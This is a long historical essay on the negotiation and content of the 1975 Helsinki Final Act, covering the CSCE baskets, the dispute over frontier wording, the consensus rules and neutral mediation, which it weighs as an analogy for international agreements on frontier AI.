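# The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as a Precedent for Agreements on Security, Technology and Advanced AI

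## What was the Helsinki Final Act, and how can it serve as a precedent?

The Helsinki Final Act is an agreement that the leaders of 35 states signed in Helsinki, Finland, on 1 August 1975. It concluded the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a negotiation between the two sides of the Cold War and the European countries that belonged to neither. The signatories put promises about borders, military exercises, trade, science, family visits, the press and human rights into one text, which was a political commitment, not a treaty. They also agreed to meet again to review how they were keeping those promises. The later meetings grew into the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which still exists.

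### Two alliances and détente

Thirty years after the Second World War, two military alliances divided most of Europe between them. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) consisted of the United States, Canada and thirteen European countries. The Warsaw Pact consisted of the Soviet Union and six communist states in Eastern Europe. The line between the alliances ran through Germany, where the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany) belonged to NATO and the German Democratic Republic (East Germany) belonged to the Warsaw Pact. The wartime allies had never signed a peace treaty with Germany, and Soviet leaders wanted some other document to confirm the borders of 1945.

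The idea of a conference was already old by then. The Soviet Union proposed one on 10 February 1954, according to a US government briefing, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975). SHR Monitor's *The Helsinki Final Act* (2026) traces the idea to Winston Churchill in 1953. Western governments rejected the Soviet plan. A major reason was that it left out the United States and Canada, according to the Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2024), a staff overview from a US government body that monitors the Act.

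Détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, changed the answer. The thaw had narrow limits. Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, seven months before the Warsaw Pact renewed its appeal for a conference. But Finnish diplomats travelled between capitals to gather support, and West Germany's chancellor, Willy Brandt, began to deal directly with the communist governments to the east, a policy known as Ostpolitik. NATO governments said they would come to a conference once there was an agreement on Berlin, the most dangerous point of contact between the blocs. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France signed one in September 1971. In May 1972 the two superpowers concluded SALT I, the first agreement to limit their strategic nuclear weapons. CVCE's *Improvements in East–West relations*, from a Luxembourg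 research centre on European history, treats SALT I as a mark of the same wish for détente. Preparatory talks for the conference opened in Helsinki in November 1972.

### Who signed, and what they promised

All fifteen members of NATO and all seven members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Act. The other thirteen signatories belonged to neither alliance. CVCE sorts most of them into neutral countries (Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland), non-aligned countries (Cyprus, Malta and Yugoslavia) and micro-states (the Holy See, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino). The other two were Ireland and Spain. Albania refused to take part, and Andorra was also absent. The leaders signed in the alphabetical order of their countries' French names. Germany is *Allemagne* in French, so Helmut Schmidt of West Germany and Erich Honecker of East Germany were the first two to sign. Gerald Ford signed for the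 United States and Leonid Brezhnev for the Soviet Union.

The CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) has three main parts, which participants called baskets. According to the Helsinki Commission, the name comes from delegates putting their written proposals into a separate physical basket for each field.

Basket I concerns security and opens with ten principles for relations between the signatories: sovereign equality, no threat or use of force, inviolability of frontiers, territorial integrity, peaceful settlement of disputes, non-intervention in internal affairs, respect for human rights, self-determination of peoples, co-operation among states, and good faith in carrying out international law. The seventh principle places human rights in the security basket, and the signatories agreed to interpret each principle in the light of the others. The basket also contains confidence-building measures,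 which make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces. The main one was a promise to give at least 21 days' notice of any military exercise with more than 25,000 troops. Governments also said they would invite foreign observers to exercises, though each host decided how many could come and what they could do.

Basket II covers the economy, science and technology, and the environment. Most of its wording is mild. Governments undertook to "encourage" contacts between firms, publish trade statistics, work towards common technical standards and ease visits by foreign scientists. They listed promising fields for joint research, from crop irrigation to space, including computers, telecommunications and information systems. They left the choice of projects to the institutes and companies concerned. The briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library shows that Washington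 expected little from Basket II. American negotiators pursued no major economic aims in it and mainly made sure that nothing in the text would conflict with US trade law.

Basket III deals with people and information. The signatories promised to look favourably on applications to visit relatives abroad, to join family members in another country or to marry a foreigner. A family whose application to reunite had failed could apply again at reasonably short intervals, and would pay a fee only if the authorities said yes. The basket also covers the sale of foreign newspapers, the working conditions of foreign journalists, and exchanges in culture and education. The American briefing credits "energetic efforts" by the United States, its allies and the neutral states for getting these subjects onto the agenda.

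The last chapter provides for follow-up, and some accounts count it as a fourth basket. Governments disagreed about how permanent the arrangements should be, and compromised by scheduling one meeting of senior officials, in Belgrade in 1977, to decide whether and how to hold others. There was no permanent secretariat, and the host country of each meeting supplied the staff. *The Helsinki Final Act of the CSCE in 1975*, by Dodis, the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, records that the Swiss president, Pierre Graber, told the summit its results meant "both little and a lot". He said they meant little if they were the end of a long exercise, and a lot if they opened a new period in international relations.

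### From the first talks to the OSCE

The table gives the main dates, most of them from CVCE's *Key dates of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1972 to June 1973 | Preparatory talks in Helsinki settle the agenda in a document called the Blue Book |
| 3–7 July 1973 | Foreign ministers open the conference in Helsinki |
| 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975 | Diplomats negotiate the text in Geneva |
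| 30 July to 1 August 1975 | Leaders meet in Helsinki and sign the Final Act |
| October 1977 to March 1978 | First follow-up meeting, Belgrade |
| November 1980 to September 1983 | Second follow-up meeting, Madrid |
| November 1986 to January 1989 | Third follow-up meeting, Vienna |
| 19–21 November 1990 | Paris summit adopts the Charter of Paris and sets up the first permanent bodies |
| 1 January 1995 | The CSCE becomes the OSCE |

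The last entry was mainly a change of name, which the OSCE (1995) said had "no effect on the character of its commitments". The organisation now has 57 participating states, because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up into separate countries and a few others joined, most recently Mongolia in 2012. It still takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, so a single state can block them.

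Ian Bond, a former British diplomat at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, recalls that many people in the West first saw the Act as a Soviet victory. Dissidents and Western governments then used its human rights promises to put pressure on communist rulers, and *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (Bond 2025) credits the Act with a key role in ending the Cold War. Bond also writes that Vladimir Putin has since violated all ten of the Act's principles, and that European security is worse than it was in 1975. Any case for using Helsinki as a model has to account for both the Act's role in ending the Cold War and these later violations.

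### What "precedent" means here

The Helsinki Final Act is a precedent for AI agreements only in the looser sense of an analogy, a past case similar enough to a present problem that we can learn something about the problem from it. Negotiators on AI do not have to follow it in the way that courts follow earlier rulings.

The present problem concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At a 2023 summit in Britain, more than twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from systems that do not act as their makers intend. They adopted a declaration that describes many of these risks as "inherently international" and best met by cooperation (quoted in Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

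Most writers who look for historical precedents for AI governance turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, and its findings are a good guide to what any historical comparison can offer. Hatz accepts the differences between the two technologies that critics usually cite against the analogy, but finds that writers use it in three ways that do not depend on close similarity.

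Precedents can supply vocabulary. Nuclear strategists spent decades working out ideas such as deterrence, which writers on AI can borrow while specifying where AI differs. Hatz's example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which rival powers hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Precedents can also serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some authors conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. More hopefully, the plan makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious ideas for AI without sounding naive, because it shows that serious people once proposed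 that states give up control of atomic energy.

Problems arise when writers treat a historical case as a blueprint. Many have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons. Most of the analyses that Hatz reviewed stress that this model fits AI badly. Nuclear material is physical and hard to make, while AI software is intangible and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, and no event has produced a shared view of its dangers as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

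Some weaknesses are common to all historical reasoning. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given agreement, and a single case is weak evidence for a general rule. Authors also choose which moment to compare. Hatz notes that some studies look at the scientists of the 1940s and others at the arms control treaties of later decades, and a different choice may well lead to a different lesson.

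All of this applies to Helsinki too, although that is an inference, since Hatz's review is about nuclear history. Helsinki is in one way a more distant comparison, because it was not an agreement about a single dangerous technology. But it shares a negotiating problem with AI, since in both cases governments distrust one another, want different things and cannot easily check one another's conduct. There is also a risk of choosing precedents only because they turned out well. People remember Helsinki because the Cold War ended peacefully, and few remember the talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe, which began in Vienna in 1973 with many of the same governments and closed in 1989 without an agreement.

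It is also hard to tell whether the Act improved East-West relations or resulted from their improvement. British Foreign Office analysts judged the OSCE far more a "weather-vane" of East-West politics than a "weather-maker" in the UK government's *What is the OSCE?* (2015). If that was already true of the CSCE in 1975, the Act reflected an easing of tensions that had other causes, and copying its text would not reproduce that easing.

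The Helsinki Final Act is still worth studying, even though it contained no inspections. Wasil and colleagues examined five other arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive technology. They concluded that strong verification, meaning inspection or technical checks on whether parties keep their word, is essential. But many researchers expect verification to be the hardest part of an AI agreement. Hatz reports that where verification isn't feasible, authors look instead to shared norms, openness and confidence-building measures, and Helsinki offers long experience of those.

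### A four-step test

The Helsinki Final Act has too many parts, which fared too differently, for a comparison of Helsinki and AI as wholes to settle much. Asking four questions about one feature at a time is more useful.

1. What did the feature do? The answer should be a change that people could observe, such as a notice sent or a visa granted.
2. By what mechanism did it do this? Without an answer, the feature may be getting credit for something else that happened in the same years.
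3. Under which conditions did the mechanism work?
4. Do those conditions hold for AI, or could governments create them?

The promise to announce large military exercises led governments to tell one another in advance about troop movements that might otherwise look like preparations for an attack. A general who saw tanks moving could check them against the notice, and a large movement that nobody had announced would stand out. This could work only if outsiders could see the tanks and both sides counted troops in roughly the same way.

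A loose analogy may fail on the fourth question. Suppose governments promised to announce the training of very large AI models, with the threshold set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. This threshold would correspond to the 25,000 troops in the Final Act. But a training run takes place inside a data centre, and a rival government would need some way of noticing one that nobody had announced. Without it, the rival would have to take the notices on trust, and the likeness to 1975 would be superficial. Finding this out would still help negotiators, because they would learn which condition is missing and what they would have to build first.

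## Why did rivals sign, and what did they agree about borders?

Whether any part of the Helsinki Final Act can work elsewhere depends partly on why governments accepted it. They had different goals. The Soviet Union wanted the conference mainly to secure a declaration that Europe's frontiers were inviolable, while West Germany cared most about a single sentence qualifying that declaration. Much of the rest mattered to one group of governments but bored or alarmed another.

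### What each party wanted

Moscow's aims shrank over time. *Towards a Pan-European Security* (Hotta, 2026) traces them to the Soviet effort to keep West Germany disarmed. In February 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed an all-German government and the withdrawal of foreign troops from Germany. A week later he added a security treaty for the whole of Europe. West Germany joined NATO the next year, and the Soviet Union responded by founding the Warsaw Pact, under a treaty that would lapse once a European security treaty came into force. As late as 1966 the pact called for both alliances to dissolve. In its appeal of March 1969, the pact dropped the demands that Western governments could never accept, including excluding the United States. It asked them to recognise the territorial and political status quo and to guarantee that nobody would try to change it by force.

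According to the CIA's *Soviet Expectations of a European Security Conference* (1972), Soviet leaders most wanted the conference to confirm, in place of a peace treaty, the border between Germany and Poland along the rivers Oder and Neisse and the existence of two German states. They also had China in mind, because Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in March 1969 and a quiet Europe would leave Moscow freer to deal with that front. Their second priority, after a declaration of principles, was a permanent organisation that would give Moscow more say in Western Europe, which they did not get in 1975.

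West Germany wanted to keep reunification possible. When it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1970, it also issued a "letter on German unity" stating its aim of a peaceful Europe where the German nation could reunite by free choice. In October 1974, Helmut Schmidt told Leonid Brezhnev that West Germany's only vital interest in the conference was the wording on peaceful changes of frontier, according to Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe*, a history of West German policy towards the CSCE. Bonn's other practical aim was to help families divided by the German border.

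The nine members of the European Community, who had begun to coordinate their foreign policies in 1970, wanted people and information to move more freely. In September 1974 they agreed on a list of priorities for Basket III, but some pressed harder than others. Schmidt's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said privately that the West should drop half of its demands in that basket, because the number of Western newspapers at Soviet kiosks mattered far less than personal contacts.

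The United States at first wanted little from the conference, and the US State Department's historians describe both Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger as sceptical of holding it at all. In 1974 Kissinger said of the negotiators, "They can write it in Swahili for all I care" (quoted in Gaens 2026, *Looking back to the Helsinki Final Act*). This indifference proved useful because Kissinger, who would accept any text on frontiers that satisfied the West Germans, could carry drafts between Bonn and Moscow without defending one of his own.

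A conference offered the neutral states a voice in decisions that the two alliances might otherwise make without them. Gaens explains that after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, hoped a conference would ease Soviet pressure on Finnish neutrality and let him put off a Soviet demand that Finland recognise East Germany. The Final Act affirms that states have a right to neutrality. Switzerland brought a draft convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but obtained only a promise that experts would meet to continue work on it.

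### What earlier agreements had already settled

By the time diplomats began talks in Geneva in September 1973, West Germany had dealt with most of the border question in separate treaties. In the Moscow Treaty of August 1970, West Germany and the Soviet Union renounced force and agreed to treat Europe's existing frontiers as inviolable. The Warsaw Treaty of December 1970 applied this to Poland's western border. The Berlin Agreement of 1971 secured civilian access to West Berlin, and the two German states established official relations in the Basic Treaty of December 1972. West Germany signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia in December 1973, after the Geneva talks had begun.

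The conference depended on some of these agreements more than others. NATO insisted that the Berlin settlement come first. Hakkarainen records that France was ready to start before the settlement was complete, but Bonn refused and NATO kept to its condition. The CIA observed that Soviet officials never liked to admit that the conference had to wait for Berlin and the German treaties, but in practice they tolerated the delay. Once all three agreements were assured in May 1972, Soviet officials pressed for a conference at once.

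The prospect of a conference also influenced West Germany's treaty negotiations. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr offered West German support for a conference as an inducement during the talks that led to the Moscow Treaty. Hakkarainen finds that the offer contributed to the agreement, but Bonn could use it only once. By the summer of 1972, the conference was putting pressure on Bonn instead. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had agreed to start the preparatory talks in November, and Bahr was hurrying to finish the Basic Treaty before then.

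The Final Act's text is harder to connect to the strategic arms talks. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, so neither could hope to redraw Europe by force without intolerable losses. This probably made a conference about the status quo more attractive, but the formal precondition for it was an agreement on Berlin, not SALT. The superpowers did handle the conference and arms control together. In February 1975 Kissinger suggested to Gerald Ford that they hold the CSCE's closing meeting in July and a summit with Brezhnev in September, to avoid holding the two too close together. West German officials had suspected for months that Washington was softening on the CSCE to get progress on arms control.

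Hotta argues that the Soviet Union had largely achieved its original aims before Helsinki, through the Basic Treaty and American recognition of East Germany in 1974, but leaves open why it still insisted on a summit. The CIA had offered a partial answer in 1972. The German treaties already contained the essentials of territorial recognition, but they bound only their signatories, and Moscow wanted a wider framework. A handful of states had already reached a settlement, and the Final Act extended it to 35. The conference would probably have failed if it had been forced to settle Berlin and the status of East Germany. A model based on Helsinki should therefore include the years of bilateral bargaining before 1973.

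### The ten principles

The table summarises what each of the ten principles commits states to do, following the text of the Final Act.

| Principle | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| I. Sovereign equality | Let every state choose its own political system, laws and alliances, or neutrality |
| II. No threat or use of force | Make no attack, armed reprisal or show of force to extract concessions |
| III. Inviolability of frontiers | Assault no frontier in Europe, and neither seize territory nor demand it |
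| IV. Territorial integrity | Do not occupy or acquire territory by unlawful force, or recognise the result as legal |
| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | Use negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means |
| VI. Non-intervention | Stay out of other states' domestic affairs, "regardless of their mutual relations" |
| VII. Human rights | Respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and the right to know one's rights |
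| VIII. Self-determination | Let peoples decide their own internal and external political status |
| IX. Co-operation | Work together in all fields, with a part for organisations and individuals |
| X. Good faith | Keep legal obligations and pay "due regard" to the Final Act itself |

The Act describes all ten principles as of primary significance, so none formally outranks another. West Germany nevertheless fought over their order. It first asked for an explicit link between the ban on force and the principle on frontiers. Brezhnev rejected that in May 1973, and West Germany settled for placing the ban immediately before the frontiers principle, as in the Moscow Treaty, so that readers would be more likely to take "inviolable" to mean that nobody may change a frontier by force.

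Principle III has two sentences. In the first, states regard one another's frontiers as inviolable and promise to refrain "now and in the future from assaulting these frontiers". Western delegations insisted on "assaulting" because it suggests violence. The Soviet delegation could accept the word because the Russian text uses *posyagat*, which is closer to "encroaching" and so covers more than an armed attack. Sadigbayli (2022) describes this compromise in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act* and points out that no earlier multilateral agreement had made the inviolability of frontiers a separate principle. The principle's second sentence goes beyond violence in every language version, since it also rules out demands for another state's territory.

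Principle IV protects the territory within a state's frontiers. It forbids military occupation and the acquisition of territory by force in breach of international law. It ends, "No such occupation or acquisition will be recognized as legal."

West Germany needed a qualification to Principle III, on frontiers, and got it in Principle I, under which frontiers "can be changed, in accordance with international law ...". Principle VIII, on self-determination, gave West Germany some further support, because a people's right to choose its external status could include uniting with another state. But many signatories had minorities or separatist movements. Canada, with Quebec in mind, objected when France proposed to put self-determination into Principle III. Cyprus, Greece, Spain, Romania and Poland accepted Principle VIII provisionally, on condition that the text would balance it with territorial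 integrity. Under the final version, states are to respect self-determination in line with international law, including the rules on territorial integrity.

### How diplomats negotiated one sentence

In February 1972, West German officials first proposed to their allies a reference to peaceful change of frontiers. They feared that a bare statement that frontiers were inviolable would let Moscow argue that nobody could ever alter them, even if both German states wished to unite. They needed to block that argument without seeming to attack the treaties they had just signed, so they preferred to act through joint Western positions. In the European Community, they argued that a future European Union might change or abolish borders.

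A French draft of October 1973 included a sentence on peaceful border changes in the principle on frontiers. The Warsaw Pact governments accepted that sovereign states could agree to adjust a border, but objected to saying so in that principle. According to Sadigbayli, they feared it would legitimise a political campaign for new borders. On 5 April 1974, under pressure to show results, the negotiators in Geneva approved the principle on frontiers without the sentence. They wrote it on a separate sheet, to go into one of the principles later.

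The "floating sentence" alarmed the West German government, which could not control where it would be placed in the Act and disliked its wording. The sentence was meant to keep open the possibility of changing borders, but it read like a restriction because it allowed change "only" under certain conditions. West Germany's allies were reluctant to reopen an agreed text, and British diplomats complained of West Germany's "erratic and sudden changes of direction". Genscher became foreign minister a few weeks later. He came from Halle, in East Germany, and had helped to draft the letter on German unity. At a dinner in Ottawa in June, he told the American, British and French foreign ministers that no West German government could sign the Act without a clear reference to peaceful change, and they agreed to support him.

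The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, again refused to put the sentence in Principle III, but told Kissinger that putting it in Principle I was possible. Kissinger improvised a new version on a piece of paper. The argument was then about the word "only" and where to put the phrase about international law. The table shows how the wording changed across the drafts that Hakkarainen reproduces.

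| Date | Author | Wording | Difficulty for Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 1974 | Negotiators in Geneva | Change "only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement" | Restrictive, with three conditions |
| 26 July 1974 | United States | "In accordance with international law" opens the sentence, and "only" disappears | None |
| September 1974 | Gromyko | Change "only through peaceful means and by agreement" | "Only" returns |
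| 21 January 1975 | United States | The legal phrase moves to a place just after "consider" | None, although Washington sent it without warning Bonn |
| 17 February 1975 | Gromyko | No "only", but no comma between "changed" and "in accordance" | International law still looks like a separate condition |
| March 1975 | West Germany, through the United States | The same words with the comma | None |

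Gromyko disowned his September version a month later and said the correct text had "only" before "in accordance with international law". West German officials believed Moscow was circulating contradictory versions to divide them from their allies.

The last dispute concerned a comma. Without it, the sentence seemed to require a change of frontier to be lawful, peaceful and agreed. The Soviet Union could then object that German unification was unlawful for some other reason, even if both German states wanted it. With a comma on each side, the phrase about international law becomes an aside, which supports the West German view that any peaceful and agreed change is already lawful. West German talking points of 21 February 1975 called the insertion of the comma "an indispensable goal". American diplomats had noticed the problem when the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Anatoly Kovalev, handed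 them the text. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks, Kovalev insisted that the commas were "exactly where they should be". Two weeks later Moscow accepted the extra comma, and the United States registered the sentence on 17 March.

Bonn wanted these details in 1975, which Kissinger thought "totally ridiculous", so that it could show it had never agreed to a permanent division of Germany. They could hardly have decided whether the country would reunite. When it did in 1990, punctuation mattered far less than Soviet consent and the collapse of the East German government.

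Putting the sentence on peaceful border changes in Principle I suited both sides. West Germany could describe such changes as a normal right of sovereign states, whereas in Principle III they would have looked like an exception to a ban. East European governments could emphasise that a sovereign state has to consent to any change in its own borders.

### How both sides could claim a gain

The border provisions use deliberate ambiguity, wording that rivals can all accept because each can read it in its own way. Without misquoting the text, Soviet leaders could tell their public that the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe had accepted the frontiers of 1945, and Schmidt could tell the Helsinki summit that frontiers are inviolable but that "one must be able to change them by peaceful means and by agreement".

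The two sides could agree on borders because a government can promise not to attack a border while still denying that its neighbour has a lawful right to the land behind it. According to Sadigbayli, West Germany and France said in the negotiations that they would treat frontiers as inviolable "irrespective of the legal status". The American briefing in the Ford Library states that Western acceptance of inviolability was not formal recognition of existing frontiers and did not make them "immutable". Another clause says that the declaration does not affect existing rights, obligations and treaties, which protected the rights that the four wartime allies still held over Berlin and Germany as a whole.

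Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the hardest case. The Soviet Union had annexed all three in 1940, and the United States had never recognised the annexation. Shortly before leaving for Helsinki, Ford told a group of Americans of East European descent that this policy would not change, and leaders of other NATO countries made similar statements about their own policies. The last sentence of Principle IV, which refuses recognition to conquests, gives Ford's position weaker support than it seems to, because it follows a promise about future conduct and does not mention 1940. A better argument is that the Act does not require a state to recognise any particular border, and that refusing recognition is not a demand for territory, which Principle III would forbid. The Act therefore left the Western position on the Baltic states intact but gave those states no new help.

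This kind of ambiguity suits a question that nobody has to decide soon. In 1975 no government expected to redraw Germany's borders within a few years, so the two readings could coexist. Ambiguity would be far less useful in a rule that officials have to apply every month, such as one on giving notice of military exercises.

### The charge that the West had conceded Eastern Europe

Many Americans thought Ford was giving away too much. Those with family roots in Eastern Europe feared that the Act would confirm Soviet domination of the region and the annexation of the Baltic states. Several senators asked Ford to delay the summit. He drew more criticism by declining to meet the exiled Soviet writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn shortly before the conference, and he continued to receive hostile letters after explaining his Baltic policy.

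Ford replied that the commitments were political and moral, and that they added nothing to what the United States had already accepted in documents such as the United Nations Charter. "If it all fails, Europe will be no worse off than it is now," he said in July 1975. He added that if even part of it succeeded, people in Eastern Europe would be better off.

This reply is strong on territory. Soviet power in Eastern Europe rested on troops and communist parties, and the West gave up no land, legal claim or realistic plan to change the situation. If anyone had made a major concession over borders, it was West Germany, in the treaties of 1970 to 1972.

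The critics had a stronger case about legitimacy. The CIA had predicted that Moscow would use a conference to gain formal acquiescence in Eastern Europe's political systems as well as its borders. Principle I affirms each state's right to choose its system but does not require that its people have a say in the choice, and Principle VI gave communist governments a text to cite against foreign criticism. The summit also brought Brezhnev prestige, regardless of the document's wording. Western governments had obtained promises on human rights in the same document, but in the summer of 1975 nobody could know whether those would have any effect.

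The argument continued into the 1976 election. Ronald Reagan made the Act a central issue in his campaign against Ford for the Republican nomination, and the Democratic candidate, Jimmy Carter, attacked it too. In a televised debate that October, Ford answered a question about the agreement by saying there was "no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe". He spent the following week defending the remark, and lost the election in November.

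## How did 35 governments negotiate one text?

The treaties of 1970 to 1972 had removed the disputes most likely to wreck a conference, but they left open what a conference would discuss and how it would make decisions. Diplomats spent more than six months on those questions before they began drafting the Final Act. These preliminary talks did much to determine what Moscow would concede in return for its declaration on frontiers, though Soviet negotiators had expected them to be a formality.

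### Finland's invitation

A Western government that accepted the Warsaw Pact's appeal of March 1969 would have seemed to accept a Soviet plan. Finland offered an alternative in a memorandum of 5 May 1969. It proposed to host a carefully prepared conference and promised that taking part would not imply diplomatic recognition of anyone. The promise mattered because most Western governments did not yet recognise East Germany. It was credible because, as Gaens points out, Finland was the only Western European country with equal relations with both German states.

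Bürgisser and Zala trace the replies in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, a 2026 collection of 104 diplomatic documents. Austria was the first to answer favourably. Most Western and neutral governments insisted that the United States take part. Turkey wanted the agenda agreed beforehand and warned that a conference "where anyone can bring up any topic they wish" would do more harm than good.

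In November 1970 Finland suggested that the ambassadors already posted to Helsinki hold the first discussions. That way governments could explore the idea of a conference without sending special delegations or admitting that one had begun. Once the Berlin agreement was secure, Finland invited the ambassadors to start on 22 November 1972.

### Preparatory talks at Dipoli

The delegates met in the students' union at Dipoli, outside Helsinki. Thomas Elliott, the British ambassador, described his colleagues sitting around a large hexagon of tables with "very little idea of what awaited them". At first they held one full session a day, but later they split into working groups and governments sent specialists. Many ambassadors dropped out because they had neither the time nor the wish to master subjects ranging from divided countries to migrant labour.

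Soviet and Western governments disagreed about the purpose of the preparatory talks, which lasted 199 days. Brian Fall, the deputy head of the British delegation, recalled that Soviet diplomats wanted them to last "a week and a half", long enough to fix an agenda, a date and a place for the conference. *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), by the British Foreign Office's historians, quotes Fall and explains that Western governments would not commit themselves to a conference until they knew it would discuss their subjects in detail.

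On 15 January 1973 Belgium, Italy and Denmark submitted draft instructions for each of the conference's future committees. NATO and the European Community had already approved them. The Warsaw Pact delegations had brought only rough drafts, so the conference worked from the Western texts. Swiss diplomats sorted all the proposals into a single document, and delegates grouped the subjects into baskets. The nine members of the Community did most of the arguing, while the American delegation stayed in the background, partly to avoid suspicion of a private deal with Moscow.

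Soviet diplomats wanted the conference to open by the summer, but the Nine refused to name a date until they were satisfied with the instructions. The Soviets fought for narrower wording, including a clause that would have subjected human contacts to each state's laws, but gave way when they saw that there would otherwise be no conference.

On 8 June 1973 the delegates agreed on the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), which they called the Blue Book. One of its instructions was to prepare proposals "to facilitate freer movement and contacts", with particular attention to family visits, reunification and marriage. Soviet diplomats could no longer argue that these matters had no place at the conference. However, the instruction did not result in any visas, and Elliott admitted that some of the formulas did little more than hide disagreements.

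### The rules and what they achieved

The Blue Book also contains the rules of procedure. The most important rule was that the conference would decide by consensus, without voting. Consensus meant "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" and presented as an obstacle to the decision. Every government therefore had a veto, and a government that stayed silent let a decision pass. A government could also disagree without blocking a decision, either by complaining without calling its complaint an obstacle or by putting a reservation or its own interpretation on record.

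The rule protected the Soviet Union, which could count on regular support from only six of the 34 delegations at Dipoli. It also strengthened the small states. Soviet diplomats first tried to settle matters privately with the Americans, French and West Germans. This failed partly because the neutral and non-aligned delegations made clear they would reject solutions the big powers had arranged among themselves. Elliott enjoyed hearing Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies in front of their allies "in order to answer criticism by Liechtenstein".

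All states took part "in conditions of full equality", so each could make proposals, join any working group and block a decision. The CSCE charged the United States, the Soviet Union and four other large states 8.8 per cent of its costs each, and Malta 0.2 per cent, though Malta had the same veto.

The 35 governments had equal rights in the negotiations but not equal influence. When Washington and Moscow settled the sentence on peaceful border changes in March 1975, Italian diplomats complained that the interests of European unification had been "sacrificed" to the understanding between the superpowers. Bürgisser and Zala also print a British report that Soviet negotiators several times conceded points important to an ally, most often East Germany, without telling it beforehand.

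Under another rule, the conference took place "outside military alliances". This gave neutral states the same standing as everyone else, whereas the Vienna talks on conventional forces excluded them. The rule also helped Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that wanted more distance from Moscow and pursued its own policies for most of the negotiation. The Warsaw Pact, NATO and the European Community still each coordinated their members' positions throughout.

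Chairs rotated so that no government could run the conference. In Geneva, a different country chaired each main committee every day, in French alphabetical order starting from a letter drawn by lot. A chair with one day in office had little chance to steer a debate or suppress a proposal. Rotation also reduced continuity, and delegates did much of the real bargaining in informal groups. A Canadian chaired the informal group on the ten principles through the final stages.

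Separate committees and subcommittees would draft the texts for each basket, and a coordinating committee would assemble them. Because the conference would adopt the documents only at the close of its last stage, a government content with one text could withhold its final consent until another was ready. The Blue Book also left open whether heads of government or lower-ranking representatives would attend that stage, so every other participant had a say in whether Soviet leaders got the summit they badly wanted.

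### The ministers' meeting and the drafting in Geneva

Foreign ministers approved the Blue Book in Helsinki in July 1973. Elliott found the speeches disappointing, since several Western ministers said little that was new and the Warsaw Pact's ministers "said far too much that was old". Gromyko was franker in conversation with his Canadian counterpart, Mitchell Sharp, telling him that wars "were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism". Sharp replied that a lasting peace required people to overcome their mistrust through contact.

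Elliott concluded from these months that Western governments could now use Moscow's wish for a summit to get the text they wanted, as they had used its wish for a conference to get the instructions they wanted.

Drafting began in Geneva that September. Delegates had thousands of proposals to work through, according to OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*. They put disputed wording in square brackets and tried to remove the brackets one compromise at a time. Several leaders who had started the talks left office before the work was finished. In less than five months of 1974, as Hakkarainen recounts, the French president Georges Pompidou died, Willy Brandt and Richard Nixon resigned, and the British prime minister Edward Heath lost an election. Their successors inherited the procedures in the Blue Book, which nobody could change without consensus.

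### How the neutral states mediated

By June 1974 the negotiators had provisionally accepted the principle on frontiers, but Basket III was stuck. They disagreed about whether emigrants could take their savings with them and about access to foreign broadcasts. Soviet negotiators also wanted to make the whole basket subject to each state's "laws and customs", so that a government could have cited its own rules to refuse almost anything. "The negotiations are undoubtedly in crisis," according to the minutes of a meeting between Swiss ministers and their diplomats on 5 June. One option they discussed was suspending the conference for three months or longer.

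The four neutral and three non-aligned states had begun to work together in Geneva as a group of seven. Some Swiss officials disliked forming a third bloc and wanted Switzerland to keep acting independently. Others answered that the seven already divided up work and had common interests. They assumed that a proposal from the group would match Western aims "while having a better chance of being accepted by the Eastern countries". Mediators could help in this way because Soviet diplomats could accept wording from Austria or Finland that would have looked like a defeat if it had come from NATO.

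A mediator also needed the trust of both sides, as Finland discovered that month. Finnish diplomats proposed mentioning respect for national laws in the principle of non-intervention instead of in Basket III. The American delegate showed cautious interest, but the Nine thought it was too early for such a compromise. A Turkish diplomat suspected that the Finns had acted under Moscow's influence and thought they had probably hurt the proposal by not consulting the Nine.

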